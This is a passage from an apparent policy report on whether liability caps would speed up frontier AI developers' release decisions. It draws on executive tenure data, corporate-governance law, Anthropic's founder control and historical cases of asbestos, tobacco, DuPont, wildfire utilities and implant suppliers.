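A short tenure also reduces the effect of a liability cap. Suppose a disaster is equally likely in each of the ten years after release, and an executive will keep her shares for four of them. She then counts only $200 million of the $500 million saving, so she won't accept a delay that costs $400 million. A $15 billion cap would change her decision only for delays costing between $6 million and $200 million. For an owner who never sells, the range is $15 million to $500 million.

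### How long chief executives stay

In 2025, chief executives who left companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, had served an average of 8.5 years, the lowest figure since 2019, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026). Among the 500 largest companies, 45% of departing chief executives left within five years of taking the job. Chen's *H2 2025 Equilar CEO Tracker* (2026) gives an average of 7.7 years and a median of 6.2 for 64 departures from a similar group. Worldwide, however, the tenure of chief executives leaving large companies rose from 6.6 years in the first half of 2025 to 9.0 in the first half of 2026, according to O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index*.

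These figures measure full tenures, so an executive who serves 8.5 years has, on average, only about four left when making a given decision. Asbestos and tobacco claims took decades to reach the companies responsible, and by then most of the executives who made the original decisions had left.

### What managers give up to meet targets

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 senior financial executives in the autumn of 2003, and 78% said they would sacrifice long-term value to report smoother earnings (*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, 2005). In a fuller account of the survey, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), they add that 80% would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to reach an earnings target. They also described to the executives a project that would earn 16% for a company whose capital cost 12%.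 Executives put the chance of accepting it at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' earnings forecast, but at 59% if accepting it meant missing the forecast by ten cents a share.

The executives surveyed seemed to worry more about their careers than their bonuses. About 77% said that meeting targets helped management's reputation, and 40% said it helped employees earn bonuses. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one executive said. Only about a tenth of the people contacted responded, and Graham and colleagues caution that the answers reflect what executives believe rather than what they do.

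*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) comes closer to showing cause and effect. Companies often pay chief executives in shares and options that vest, or become available to sell or use, on a set date. An executive who is about to sell has a reason to raise the share price now. In the paper's 26,724 quarterly observations from 2006 to 2010, a company's investment grew less in quarters when more of its chief executive's shares and options vested. A fairly large increase in vesting (one standard deviation) went with about $1.8 million less investment a year at a company of median size, or 11% of the average rate of investment.

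This result is probably causal, because vesting dates are usually set by grants made several years earlier and so have little to do with the company's current opportunities. Whether the cuts were harmful is less certain, since some executives may have stopped wasting money. Edmans and colleagues found no improvement in operating costs or sales growth, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

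They also cite two studies that used different methods to identify causes. Ladika and Sautner found that investment fell after a change in accounting rules led some companies to let options vest early. Flammer and Bansal found that shareholder proposals to base more of executives' pay on the long term improved long-run performance.

There is less evidence about harm to outsiders. *Short-Termist Carbon Emissions* (Maeckle, 2024) found that carbon emissions grew 4.3 to 5 percentage points faster at companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that just missed them, though the two groups may also differ in other ways that affect emissions. HR Grapevine (2025) describes research finding that companies tended to increase workloads and scale back safety measures if their chief executives' pay rewarded them for making the share price more volatile. Both studies link harm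 to executives' incentives, but neither measures how executives act when a liability will arrive after they have left.

A frontier AI executive who faced pressure for quick profits and behaved like those in the vesting study would release models sooner but train smaller ones. Releasing a finished model brings in revenue at once, while training a larger one costs billions before it earns anything. But AI investors also care a great deal about growth. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that some were concerned about Anthropic's growth because its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after rising 144% in the second. Executives who want to please such investors have a reason to train larger models as well as release them sooner.

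### What executives can lose personally

Even an executive who is still in charge when the disaster happens keeps most of her money. Shareholders have limited liability, so if the company owes $200 billion, she can lose her shares, but its creditors can't take her house. Victims can sue her over her own conduct, as the Tumbler Ridge families have sued Sam Altman. But companies usually promise to pay their executives' legal costs and damages (indemnification). Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and most other large American companies, generally allows this in suits by outsiders if the executive acted in good faith.

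A bankrupt developer could not keep that promise. Companies therefore buy directors' and officers' insurance, part of which pays executives directly when the company can't. These policies often exclude claims for physical injury, so they would protect an executive better against lawsuits from shareholders than from injured victims. Delaware also lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying the company damages for mere carelessness.

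### When shareholders can sue directors

Directors lose much of this protection if they act in bad faith. The main line of cases began in 1996 with a suit over Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over allegedly illegal payments to doctors. Delaware courts now hold directors personally liable if they made no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so the money goes to the company and not to the people it injured.

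Most of these suits fail because bad faith is hard to prove, but courts have allowed some that concern safety. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 Max aircraft killed 346 people. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case. In 2023 another Delaware judge held that executives also owe a duty of oversight.

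A frontier developer with a safety framework and regular reports to its board would probably pass the first part of the test, but the second part could be harder. OpenAI's directors know that its agents broke into other companies in July 2026. If the directors ignored new warnings about similar agents, they could not plausibly claim to be surprised by the danger.

However, Delaware judges have mostly applied this duty to companies that broke the law, and have been reluctant to apply it to lawful business risks. In 2022 a judge dismissed a suit that shareholders brought against the directors of SolarWinds after hackers used the company's software to reach its customers. The judge did so partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law. A court might also dismiss a suit over an AI release that was legal but very risky.

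The duty also gives directors more reason to discuss safety reports than to delay launches. A board that reads and discusses the reports, then approves the release on schedule, has probably done enough to avoid personal liability. A cap on the company's damages would further reduce directors' exposure, because shareholders would try to recover those damages from directors as part of the company's loss.

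### Founders who can stay for decades

Many frontier developers have founders who are much harder to remove than an ordinary chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company the seven founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The share carries no right to profits, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), it lapses only after the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share follows the votes of ordinary shareholders.

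Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83, and would lose a great deal if damages bankrupted the company. But the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. As they give shares away, they could keep their say over the company while having less of their own money to lose in a disaster. Founders who plan to fund charities with the shares might still care about the share price.

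The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board through a special share, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. A disaster would not cost the trustees money, so a cap on damages gives them no financial reason to favour speed. They could choose cautious directors, but under the prospectus they have no authority over daily management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

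Control is also long-lasting at several other developers. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025 with about 13% of the shares. Elon Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and Musk controls most of the votes there. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the board of the for-profit company. The foundation owned about 26% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, so damages would reduce its wealth, unlike that of Anthropic's trustees. Altman has no controlling vote and no direct stake. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

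A founder who expects to stay for 20 years has a reason to consider liabilities that a hired executive would leave to a successor, so a liability cap could speed up a founder-led developer more than an ordinary company. But a hired chief executive may fear losing her job after a disaster, and a founder with voting control is protected from that. Zuckerberg, for example, could outvote any shareholders who wanted him to go.

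### Staff who can sell sooner

Employees have shorter horizons than the founders. Dina reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026. Together with former employees and directors who aren't founders, they could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), or about $26 billion worth at the offering price. Nobody outside the company yet knows how many they sold. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the initial 980 million shares in the offering itself (Anthropic, 2026). But they can sell more in stages from 15 December, and all the remaining restrictions end over about a year.

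Employees who can sell their shares within a year have less financial reason to worry about a disaster in 2030. They don't approve releases, but they can influence who does. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares soon at a valuation of about $86 billion, although they may have cared more about Altman or the company's work.

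Staff also change jobs. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and most of OpenAI's founders have left. A researcher who approves a safety test may be working for a rival by the time the model causes harm. Anthropic's seven founders have all stayed, so the difference in tenure between its leaders and its staff is unusually large.

A public listing may add to the pressure for quick results. In the 2003 survey, 82% of executives at listed companies said meeting earnings targets supported their share price, compared with 39% at private ones. Anthropic's shareholders can't outvote its founders, but a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money for chips or pay staff in shares.

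### A disaster before the executive leaves

These delays matter less if a catastrophe comes within a year or so, as Dario Amodei fears it might. Technology executives who left S&P 1500 companies in 2025 had served 11.3 years on average, so even a hired chief executive could easily still be in the job when it happened.

The lawsuits might continue long after she left, but she would lose money before any verdict, because investors would start estimating the damages on the day of the disaster and the shares would fall. She could also lose her job quickly. Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, nine months after the second 737 Max crash and almost two years before the suit against its directors settled. The dismissal did not ruin him financially, since he left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits.

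In the example, suppose any disaster would happen within four years of release, while the chief executive still held her shares. She would then count the full saving and accept the delay, which costs $400 million. With the $15 billion cap, however, she would release the model immediately. The sooner a disaster is likely to happen, the more a cap could affect an executive who plans to leave.

But a disaster would cost her company more than damages. Suppose that lost customers and a government ban would reduce its value from $500 billion to $100 billion before any court ruled. Cutting the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points would then save an average of $800 million in lost business and, with a 50% chance of losing in court, another $100 million in damages. The cap would reduce that saving from $900 million to $815 million. Both figures exceed the $400 million cost of the delay, so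 she would accept the delay with or without the cap. A cap therefore matters most for disasters that would create large damages but leave the business mostly intact.

The harm from scaling decisions is further away. A developer might order chips in 2026 for a model it releases in 2028, which then causes a disaster in 2031. A hired chief executive with four years left in 2026 would be gone by then, but Anthropic's founders could still control the company.

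## How did asbestos, tobacco and electricity companies behave under uncapped liability?

American asbestos and tobacco companies sold dangerous products for decades with no legal cap on their liability to the people they injured. Until 2019, California's electricity companies had no cap on their liability for wildfires, and they had to pay for burned property even if they had been careful. DuPont, a chemical company, polluted the drinking water of about 70,000 people while subject to ordinary tort law. Lawsuits later made public many of these companies' letters and memos, including what managers said about liability before the companies had to pay.

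### Asbestos

Asbestos companies had good reason to know by the 1930s that asbestos dust was dangerous. An English doctor described lung disease in a long-serving asbestos weaver in 1924, and doctors universally accepted the danger by the mid-1930s, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (Fifth Circuit, 1973).

In October 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the brake-lining maker Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at the asbestos company Johns-Manville: "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." The podcast Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making quotes the letter. It features plaintiffs' lawyers, but a judge who read the correspondence in the 1970s also saw a deliberate effort to play down the danger "for fear of the promotion of lawsuits", according to a 1978 news report reposted by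 Common Dreams (2024). So at least some managers were thinking about liability, and keeping quiet because of it, some 40 years before it became expensive.

Lawsuits looked cheap to asbestos companies at that time. One episode of the podcast, *The Less Said About Asbestos, the Better*, describes the first American asbestos suit, from 1929, in which eleven workers shared a $30,000 settlement and their lawyer had to give up asbestos cases. Workers' compensation laws also stopped most employees from suing their own employers. The law firm Baron & Budd, which represents asbestos victims, quotes a former manager at another company who asked one of the Brown brothers in the early 1940s whether he would let sick employees work until they dropped dead. "Yes. We save a lot of money that way," Brown supposedly replied. The manager gave this account as a witness decades later, so the exact words are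 doubtful.

The disease also usually appeared 10 to 25 years or more after a worker first breathed the dust, which could make a dangerous trade look safe. In 1945, researchers who surveyed pipe insulators in naval shipyards found only three cases and called the work relatively safe, but 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years. In 1965, researchers examined 1,522 insulation workers around New York and found signs of the disease in almost half of them, and in over 90% of those with more than 40 years' experience.

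Clarence Borel insulated pipes and boilers in Texas from 1936 to 1969. He knew asbestos dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. Evidence at his trial indicated that no manufacturer had told such workers how dangerous the dust was or tested the effects of its products on them, although Johns-Manville had printed a mild caution on its packages since 1964. Borel died before the trial. The jury set damages at $79,436, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in 1973. It held that a manufacturer must keep up with the science as an expert would, test its products in proportion to the danger, and warn the people who use them.

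The sum was small, but thousands of other workers could now sue on the same grounds. Johns-Manville was still solvent when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, but it faced about 16,500 suits and expected many more. The trust it set up for victims soon ran short of money and cut its payments to a small fraction of each claim.

American asbestos use peaked in 1973, the year of the Borel ruling, and fell by more than half by 1980. Liability was probably part of the reason, but the federal government also began limiting workers' exposure in 1971, and the two effects are hard to separate. In July 1974, for example, a Johns-Manville vice president wrote to customers that the company had been holding seminars on asbestos and health for nine months (Solon 1974). The seminars therefore began soon after the ruling, but Solon linked them to a proposed change in the federal dust standard.

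### Tobacco

In December 1953 American researchers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice. The heads of the large tobacco companies met that month at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm. In January 1954 they declared in more than 400 newspapers that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research. Some of their staff accepted much more in private. In 1963 the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

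Public doubt also helped the companies in court. *Lartigue v. R J Reynolds Tobacco Company* was a smoker's case that reached a federal appeals court in 1963. The trial judge had told the jury that a manufacturer's implied promise of a wholesome product did not cover harms that no human skill or foresight could have discovered, and the jury found for the companies. Under that rule, a company was safer if it could plausibly call the science unsettled than if it accepted the science.

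Smokers and their families filed hundreds of suits over the next three decades. The companies refused to settle and made each case as expensive as they could. No individual smoker collected damages after a trial until 2001. A tobacco executive in 1960 who expected his company to pay smokers nothing for the rest of his career would have been right, so expecting little liability was a sound forecast rather than a failure to consider rare events.

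Fear of liability may have kept a less dangerous cigarette off the market. In the 1970s the tobacco company Liggett developed a cigarette that caused fewer tumours in mice. James Mold, who had led the research, testified for a smoker's family in 1988 that company lawyers opposed selling it because doing so would imply that Liggett's other cigarettes were dangerous.

The tobacco companies finally paid when state governments sued them for the cost of treating sick smokers. Against the states, they could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke, which had been one of their best defences. Four states settled separately in 1997 and 1998 for about $40 billion, and the other 46 settled together in November 1998 for at least $206 billion over 25 years.

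The tobacco companies raised prices by about 45 cents a pack within days of the settlement. They also gave up billboard advertising and closed their main lobbying group. Their annual payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes they sell, so the settlement works much like a tax, and later smokers have paid a large share of it. The settlement reduced smoking mainly by raising cigarette prices. Cigarette sales had already been falling since the early 1980s, as governments raised taxes and restricted smoking in public places.

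### DuPont's decision in 1984

The asbestos and tobacco papers show managers' attitudes but not whether endangering people was profitable. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) try to answer that question for one decision at DuPont. They used thousands of internal documents to estimate what each option was worth to the company when its executives chose.

DuPont used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1984 its scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood. Two of seven babies born to exposed employees had defects of the eyes or nostrils, and DuPont had moved female workers out of the unit but had not told the neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found PFOA in it.

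The heads of nine DuPont business units met that May to decide whether to stop using the chemical, keep using it but install an incinerator, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The executives chose to carry on, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits from using the chemical until 2013 | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
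| Harm to the health of 70,000 neighbours, on a deliberately low estimate | $369 million |
| Cost of building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Legal payments that DuPont eventually made, up to 2017 | About $100 million |

On these figures, the incinerator was clearly worth buying for society. But it was worth buying for the shareholders only if the chance of having to pay was above 19%, because 19% of $100 million is about its price.

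The $100 million is the 1984 value of more than $1.1 billion in actual payments. DuPont agreed to settlements worth about $474 million in 2005 and another $670 million in 2017. Shapira and Zingales discount these at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984, which makes the 2005 settlements worth about $66 million in 1984 and the larger 2017 one about $31 million. If every payment had come ten years sooner, the total would have been $255 million, and the incinerator would have been worth buying at any chance of liability above 7.4%.

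Shapira and Zingales think the executives would have put their chance of paying below 19%, because it took several unlikely events to make DuPont pay:

- A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took up a local farmer's case.
- DuPont's own lawyer left a trail of candid emails.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people who were not yet ill to claim the cost of medical monitoring.
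- The victims' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people.

Four independent events with a 50% chance each would all happen only about 6% of the time.

That argument is weaker than it looks because it is based only on the chance that DuPont would be caught the way it was. A regulator, an employee or another lawyer might have exposed the company some other way. The result also depends on the high interest rates of 1984. At 5% a year, the same payments would have been worth about $304 million, and the incinerator would have been a good investment even at a much lower chance of liability.

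The calculation shows that ignoring the danger could have been profitable, but it is also unclear whether the executives reasoned this way. A memo of the meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, so they may have expected little harm. DuPont insiders did call the chemical the company's "number one legal issue", but the study dates that remark to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another. If it was made after 1984, it is poor evidence of what the executives expected at the meeting.

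Later documents show DuPont's response to legal risk more clearly. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the chemical's effects, executives eventually decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer held workshops on what employees should avoid writing down.

DuPont stopped using the chemical by 2013, soon after an independent panel had linked it to six diseases. The 2005 settlement had paid for the panel, so liability helped to end the pollution, even though the largest payment was still four years away. But federal regulators had also persuaded DuPont and seven other companies in 2006 to phase the chemical out by 2015. By the time DuPont's role became widely known, the managers of the 1980s had retired, died or gone unmentioned in the press, as the earlier discussion of short tenures would suggest.

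By contrast, DuPont's supplier, 3M, announced in 2000 that it would stop making the chemical, after one of its employees had taken concerns to the regulator but before it had paid large claims. DuPont then began making the chemical itself.

### Wildfires in California

Asbestos, cigarettes and C8 injured people slowly, but an AI catastrophe would more likely resemble a wildfire, which does enormous damage in a day and has an identifiable starting point.

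California's constitution requires compensation when public works damage private property, and in 1999 a state court applied this rule, known as inverse condemnation, to a privately owned electricity company. If a company's equipment starts a fire, it must pay for the property damage even if it was careful. For years the rule seemed less threatening to shareholders because companies hoped to recover the cost from customers. In November 2017 state regulators refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge customers $379 million for fires in 2007, which made it clear that shareholders could lose a great deal.

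By November 2018, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest electricity company, already faced billions of dollars in claims over fires in October 2017. Since at least 2013 it had planned to overhaul an old transmission line in the mountains near the town of Paradise, but it kept postponing the work. That November, PG&E warned about 70,000 customers that it might switch off their power because of high winds, then decided that conditions did not meet its criteria. On 8 November a worn hook on the old line broke. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of Paradise.

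PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting more than $30 billion in liabilities. It left bankruptcy in 2020 after agreeing to pay about $25.5 billion, and pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

PG&E changed its behaviour a great deal. In October 2019 it cut power to nearly a million homes and businesses during one period of high winds. In 2021 it began using fast-trip settings, which switch a line off within a tenth of a second if something such as a branch touches it. PG&E reported that ignitions on lines with these settings fell by about two-thirds in 2022, compared with the average for 2018 to 2020, though part of the fall may reflect the weather. It also promised in 2021 to bury 10,000 miles of line, at a cost of roughly $3 million a mile. PG&E estimates that burying a line removes about 98% of its risk of starting a fire.

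PG&E's power shut-offs are the nearest equivalent in these cases to holding back an AI model. With each shut-off, PG&E gave up sales and angered customers to avoid a disaster that probably would not have happened that day. It shut off power much more readily after its bankruptcy than before.

But liability was no longer unlimited for most of this period. In July 2019 California created a $21 billion wildfire fund, with shareholders and customers each paying half. It covers claims above roughly the first $1 billion. A company with a valid safety certificate repays the fund nothing if it acted reasonably, and only up to a cap based on its size if it was careless. The cap does not apply if the company consciously or wilfully disregarded safety. In 2025 the legislature added $18 billion for later fires.

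PG&E introduced its fast-trip settings and began its burial programme after a cap had reduced what it could lose. It may still have been reacting to the bankruptcy. It also had to file safety plans with the state, and a federal judge was supervising its probation for an earlier gas explosion. Customers pay for buried lines through their bills, and regulators let shareholders earn a return on the investment. An AI developer that spends three months on extra tests has no such arrangement.

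PG&E seems to have learned much less from another utility's fires than from its own. After its fires in 2007, San Diego Gas & Electric built a network of weather stations and began using planned power shut-offs to prevent wildfires. It has not caused a comparable fire since. PG&E could see all this but did not use such a shut-off until years later, in October 2018.

### The Eaton fire

The Eaton fire of January 2025 started at a Southern California Edison tower, according to county fire investigators, even though Edison had seen PG&E go bankrupt. The fire killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 buildings. Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026) reports that the line on the tower had been out of service since 1971. Lawyers for the victims say a surge on a nearby live line briefly put current back into it.

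Edison argues that a line idle for so long no longer counts as public infrastructure, so the no-fault rule does not apply. In October 2026 a judge refused to decide the point in the company's favour before trial, and a jury is due to hear the case in late January. About 38,000 plaintiffs have brought some 2,000 suits (DiGangi, *Lack of wildfire reform is having ‘dire and escalating impacts’*, 2026). By July, Edison had offered victims more than $750 million through its own compensation programme (Claims Journal, *California Utility Says It's Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims*, 2026), but only a fraction of survivors have used it (Dixon, *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits*, 2026).

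Edison could have removed a line that had carried no power for more than 50 years. The 2019 law may have weakened its incentive to do so by capping what Edison must repay for ordinary carelessness at about $4 billion. Or its managers may never have thought of a dead line as dangerous, in which case unlimited liability would not have helped. An AI developer, likewise, can only test for dangers it has thought of.

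Edison's shares fell in October 2026 as investors reacted to allegations of wilful misconduct, which could remove the cap on its liability. Lenders may react too. Edison's chief executive warned in July that the state's electricity companies faced credit downgrades unless lawmakers reduced their liability (Penrod, 2026, in *Edison CEO*).

A compromise wildfire liability bill in California, which did not give the electricity companies the protection they wanted, died without a vote at the end of August, according to CalMatters' *Wildfire liability bill dies without a vote on final day of session* (2026). Claims Journal's *California Lawmakers Adjourn Without Voting on Wildfire Bill* (2026) reports that shares in PG&E and another large electricity company rose on the news. The companies had opposed the compromise, so the rise makes sense.

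To strengthen its finances, PG&E then said it would postpone about $2 billion of investment planned for 2027 (Vacar and Rasmus, 2026, in *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse*). Edison said that without reform it would ask regulators for less money for projects that support electrification and economic growth (24/7 Wall St., 2026, in *Edison International Q3 2026*).

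These announcements are some evidence that liability for future disasters can reduce how much a company builds. But both companies wanted lawmakers to change the rules, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Such fires had also already bankrupted one of them. If the announcements are sincere, lenders' fear of liability may limit building as much as managers' fear does. The same could apply to scaling decisions at AI developers that borrow to pay for chips and data centres.

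### Why delay explains only part of the record

For each of these cases, the table shows what $1 billion of eventual damages would have been worth when managers made an important choice. It discounts damages at 10% a year, as in the earlier example of an AI disaster.

| Case | Choice | Payment or bankruptcy | Years between | Value of $1 billion at the time of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Simpson's letter, 1935 | Johns-Manville's bankruptcy, 1982 | 47 | $11 million |
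| Tobacco | Newspaper statement, 1954 | Settlement with 46 states, 1998 | 44 | $15 million |
| DuPont | Executives' meeting, 1984 | Largest settlement, 2017 | 33 | $43 million |
| PG&E | Overhaul planned but postponed, 2013 | Exit from bankruptcy, 2020 | 7 | $513 million |

The delay before their companies had to pay could by itself have made liability almost irrelevant to asbestos and tobacco executives, even if they had been certain that payment would eventually come. Delay explains PG&E's decisions much less well. PG&E more likely expected customers to bear the cost, or gave little thought to the small chance that any one old tower would start a deadly fire.

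An AI developer's position is closer to PG&E's, because an epidemic or a huge cyberattack would be obvious at once and the lawsuits might take only a few years. But a developer can't pass a $200 billion judgment on to its customers, because they are free to buy from a rival. For both reasons, liability should worry AI developers more than it worried most of these companies. However, PG&E had already seen its equipment start fires, while no AI developer has yet caused a disaster on that scale.

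### Silence instead of safety

In the asbestos, tobacco and DuPont papers, some managers worried about lawsuits long before they had to pay, and reacted by avoiding publicity, research or written records. Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier penalties can make this worse, because a company has more to gain by hiding what it knows.

An AI developer is similarly tempted to avoid tests, because a victim's lawyer could use the results against it. So removing a liability cap might lead some developers to test more and others less.

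But AI developers have already warned the public about catastrophe, so staying silent would protect them less than it protected DuPont. Avoiding tests also offers less protection than it once did, because since Borel a manufacturer can be liable for failing to test a dangerous product.

In Borel, nobody could tell which company's dust had made Clarence Borel ill, but the court still let his widow recover the unpaid damages from any of the six remaining defendants. The families in the virus example might ask for the same treatment if they could not prove which model the attacker used. Their case would be harder, though, because Borel had worked with all six companies' products, while the attacker might have used only one model.

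### The companies nobody sued

These companies are famous because something went terribly wrong. If another chemical company found a pollutant like DuPont's in its neighbours' water in 1984 and bought an incinerator, it probably never faced a lawsuit or had to publish its memos. These cases therefore make liability look less effective than it may have been. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because its good reputation made it an unlikely offender, but they don't claim it was typical. Only comparisons across many firms can show how often liability prevented harm.

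Even so, all four cases followed a similar order. The companies took their most expensive precautions, or gave up the product, only after courts or settlements had shown that the claims were real, usually while regulators were also pressing them.

If AI developers behave the same way, a liability cap passed before the first catastrophe might barely change their pace at first, because they would not yet be giving much thought to the liability it removed. The cap would affect their speed mainly after a disaster, when the surviving companies would otherwise have had the strongest reason to slow down.

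## Has liability changed which products companies launch or withdraw?

Economists have compared large groups of companies to see whether liability affects what they invent, launch and stop selling. Most of this research concerns claims that arrive often enough for an insurer to price them, such as claims over injuries from medical devices. Claims over an AI catastrophe would be rare and could bankrupt the developer, and few of the cases economists have studied resemble this.

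### Frequent claims

*Product liability, research and development, and innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. Companies with higher liability costs relative to their sales generally spent more on research. At the average level of liability costs, research spending was about 15% higher. Among companies with very high liability costs, however, higher costs went with less research.

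A company with moderate liability costs can perhaps reduce them by designing a safer product, while one with very high costs may do better to stop selling it. But companies that do a lot of research also sell more unfamiliar products, which may attract more lawsuits, so the research could be causing the liability costs. Viscusi concedes in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* that cause and effect are difficult to separate. The results are also a poor guide to catastrophes, because a company with "very high" costs here is one that pays a lot for liability every year, not one with a 0.5% chance of owing more than it owns.

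*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen faced mass litigation, with about 215,000 cases in total. In years without litigation, a company had a 37% chance of asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear a new product in an affected category. During litigation, that chance fell to about 22%.

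Applications recovered around the second year after the lawsuits ended, but the lawsuits typically lasted seven years. Industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that companies fear a redesigned product will be used as evidence that the old one was defective, so a lawsuit can delay a safer version.

The companies did not file fewer patents or launch fewer products in other categories. A smaller share of the problems reported with devices they introduced during and after litigation involved injury or death, though Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device.

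Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of its public database. Lawyers couldn't use these reports, so some devices attracted fewer lawsuits for reasons unrelated to their design. The study used this difference to check that lawsuits caused the slowdown, and again found that litigation reduced launches.

In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that the number of medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who worry about lawsuits may want safer equipment, which would give companies a reason to invent it. Malpractice claims are common and insurers routinely cover them, so this too is evidence about ordinary rather than catastrophic liability.

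### Why DuPont stopped supplying implant makers

In the 1980s, Vitek made jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of a DuPont polymer. Some of the implants broke up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had much more money. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, report that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits over sales that had brought it a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

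DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, as did several other large suppliers. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued as DuPont had been. The withdrawal affected materials for pacemakers and heart valves too, although the lawsuits concerned jaw and breast implants. These suppliers reacted much more strongly to another company's lawsuits than PG&E did to another utility's fires.

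Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The decline began immediately, two years before the supplier Dow Chemical left the market, so implant makers' own fear of lawsuits may explain part of the decline. However, American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which should have had similar fears but could more easily buy materials abroad. Congress exempted most suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later.

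The suppliers' withdrawal did not make any implant safer. Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why the suppliers left. Suppose a batch of polymer costs almost nothing to make, and the most that each customer would pay for it ranges evenly from $0 to $100. Without liability, the supplier earns the most by charging $50. If each batch also brings $50 of expected legal costs, the supplier charges $75 and sells half as much. Once those costs reach $100, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves the market.

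DuPont won at trial and still had to pay its lawyers, so a better polymer might not have helped it. Studying the risk can even make a company's position worse. In an experiment Viscusi describes, mock jurors awarded punitive damages against a company for weighing the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save, even though the company had used a federal regulator's own method. A company that stops selling the product avoids this problem.

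DuPont kept using its Teflon chemical, C8, which was worth at least $760 million to the company, but gave up the permanent implant market, which earned it almost nothing. Legal risk seems much more likely to drive a company out of a market it can easily afford to lose.

Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose product to many industries. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where large suppliers might refuse to serve the riskiest markets. As an invented example, suppose a developer worth $500 billion could earn $100 million by selling a special version of its model to virology laboratories. The sale would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, and victims would have a 50% chance of winning in court. Since the developer could lose at most the $500 billion it is worth, its expected liability would be $250 million. Tests that halved the added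 risk would still leave $125 million, so the developer would earn more by dropping the product than by making it safer. If liability were capped at $15 billion, the expected liability would be only $7.5 million, and the developer would sell the product without the tests unless they cost less than $3.75 million.

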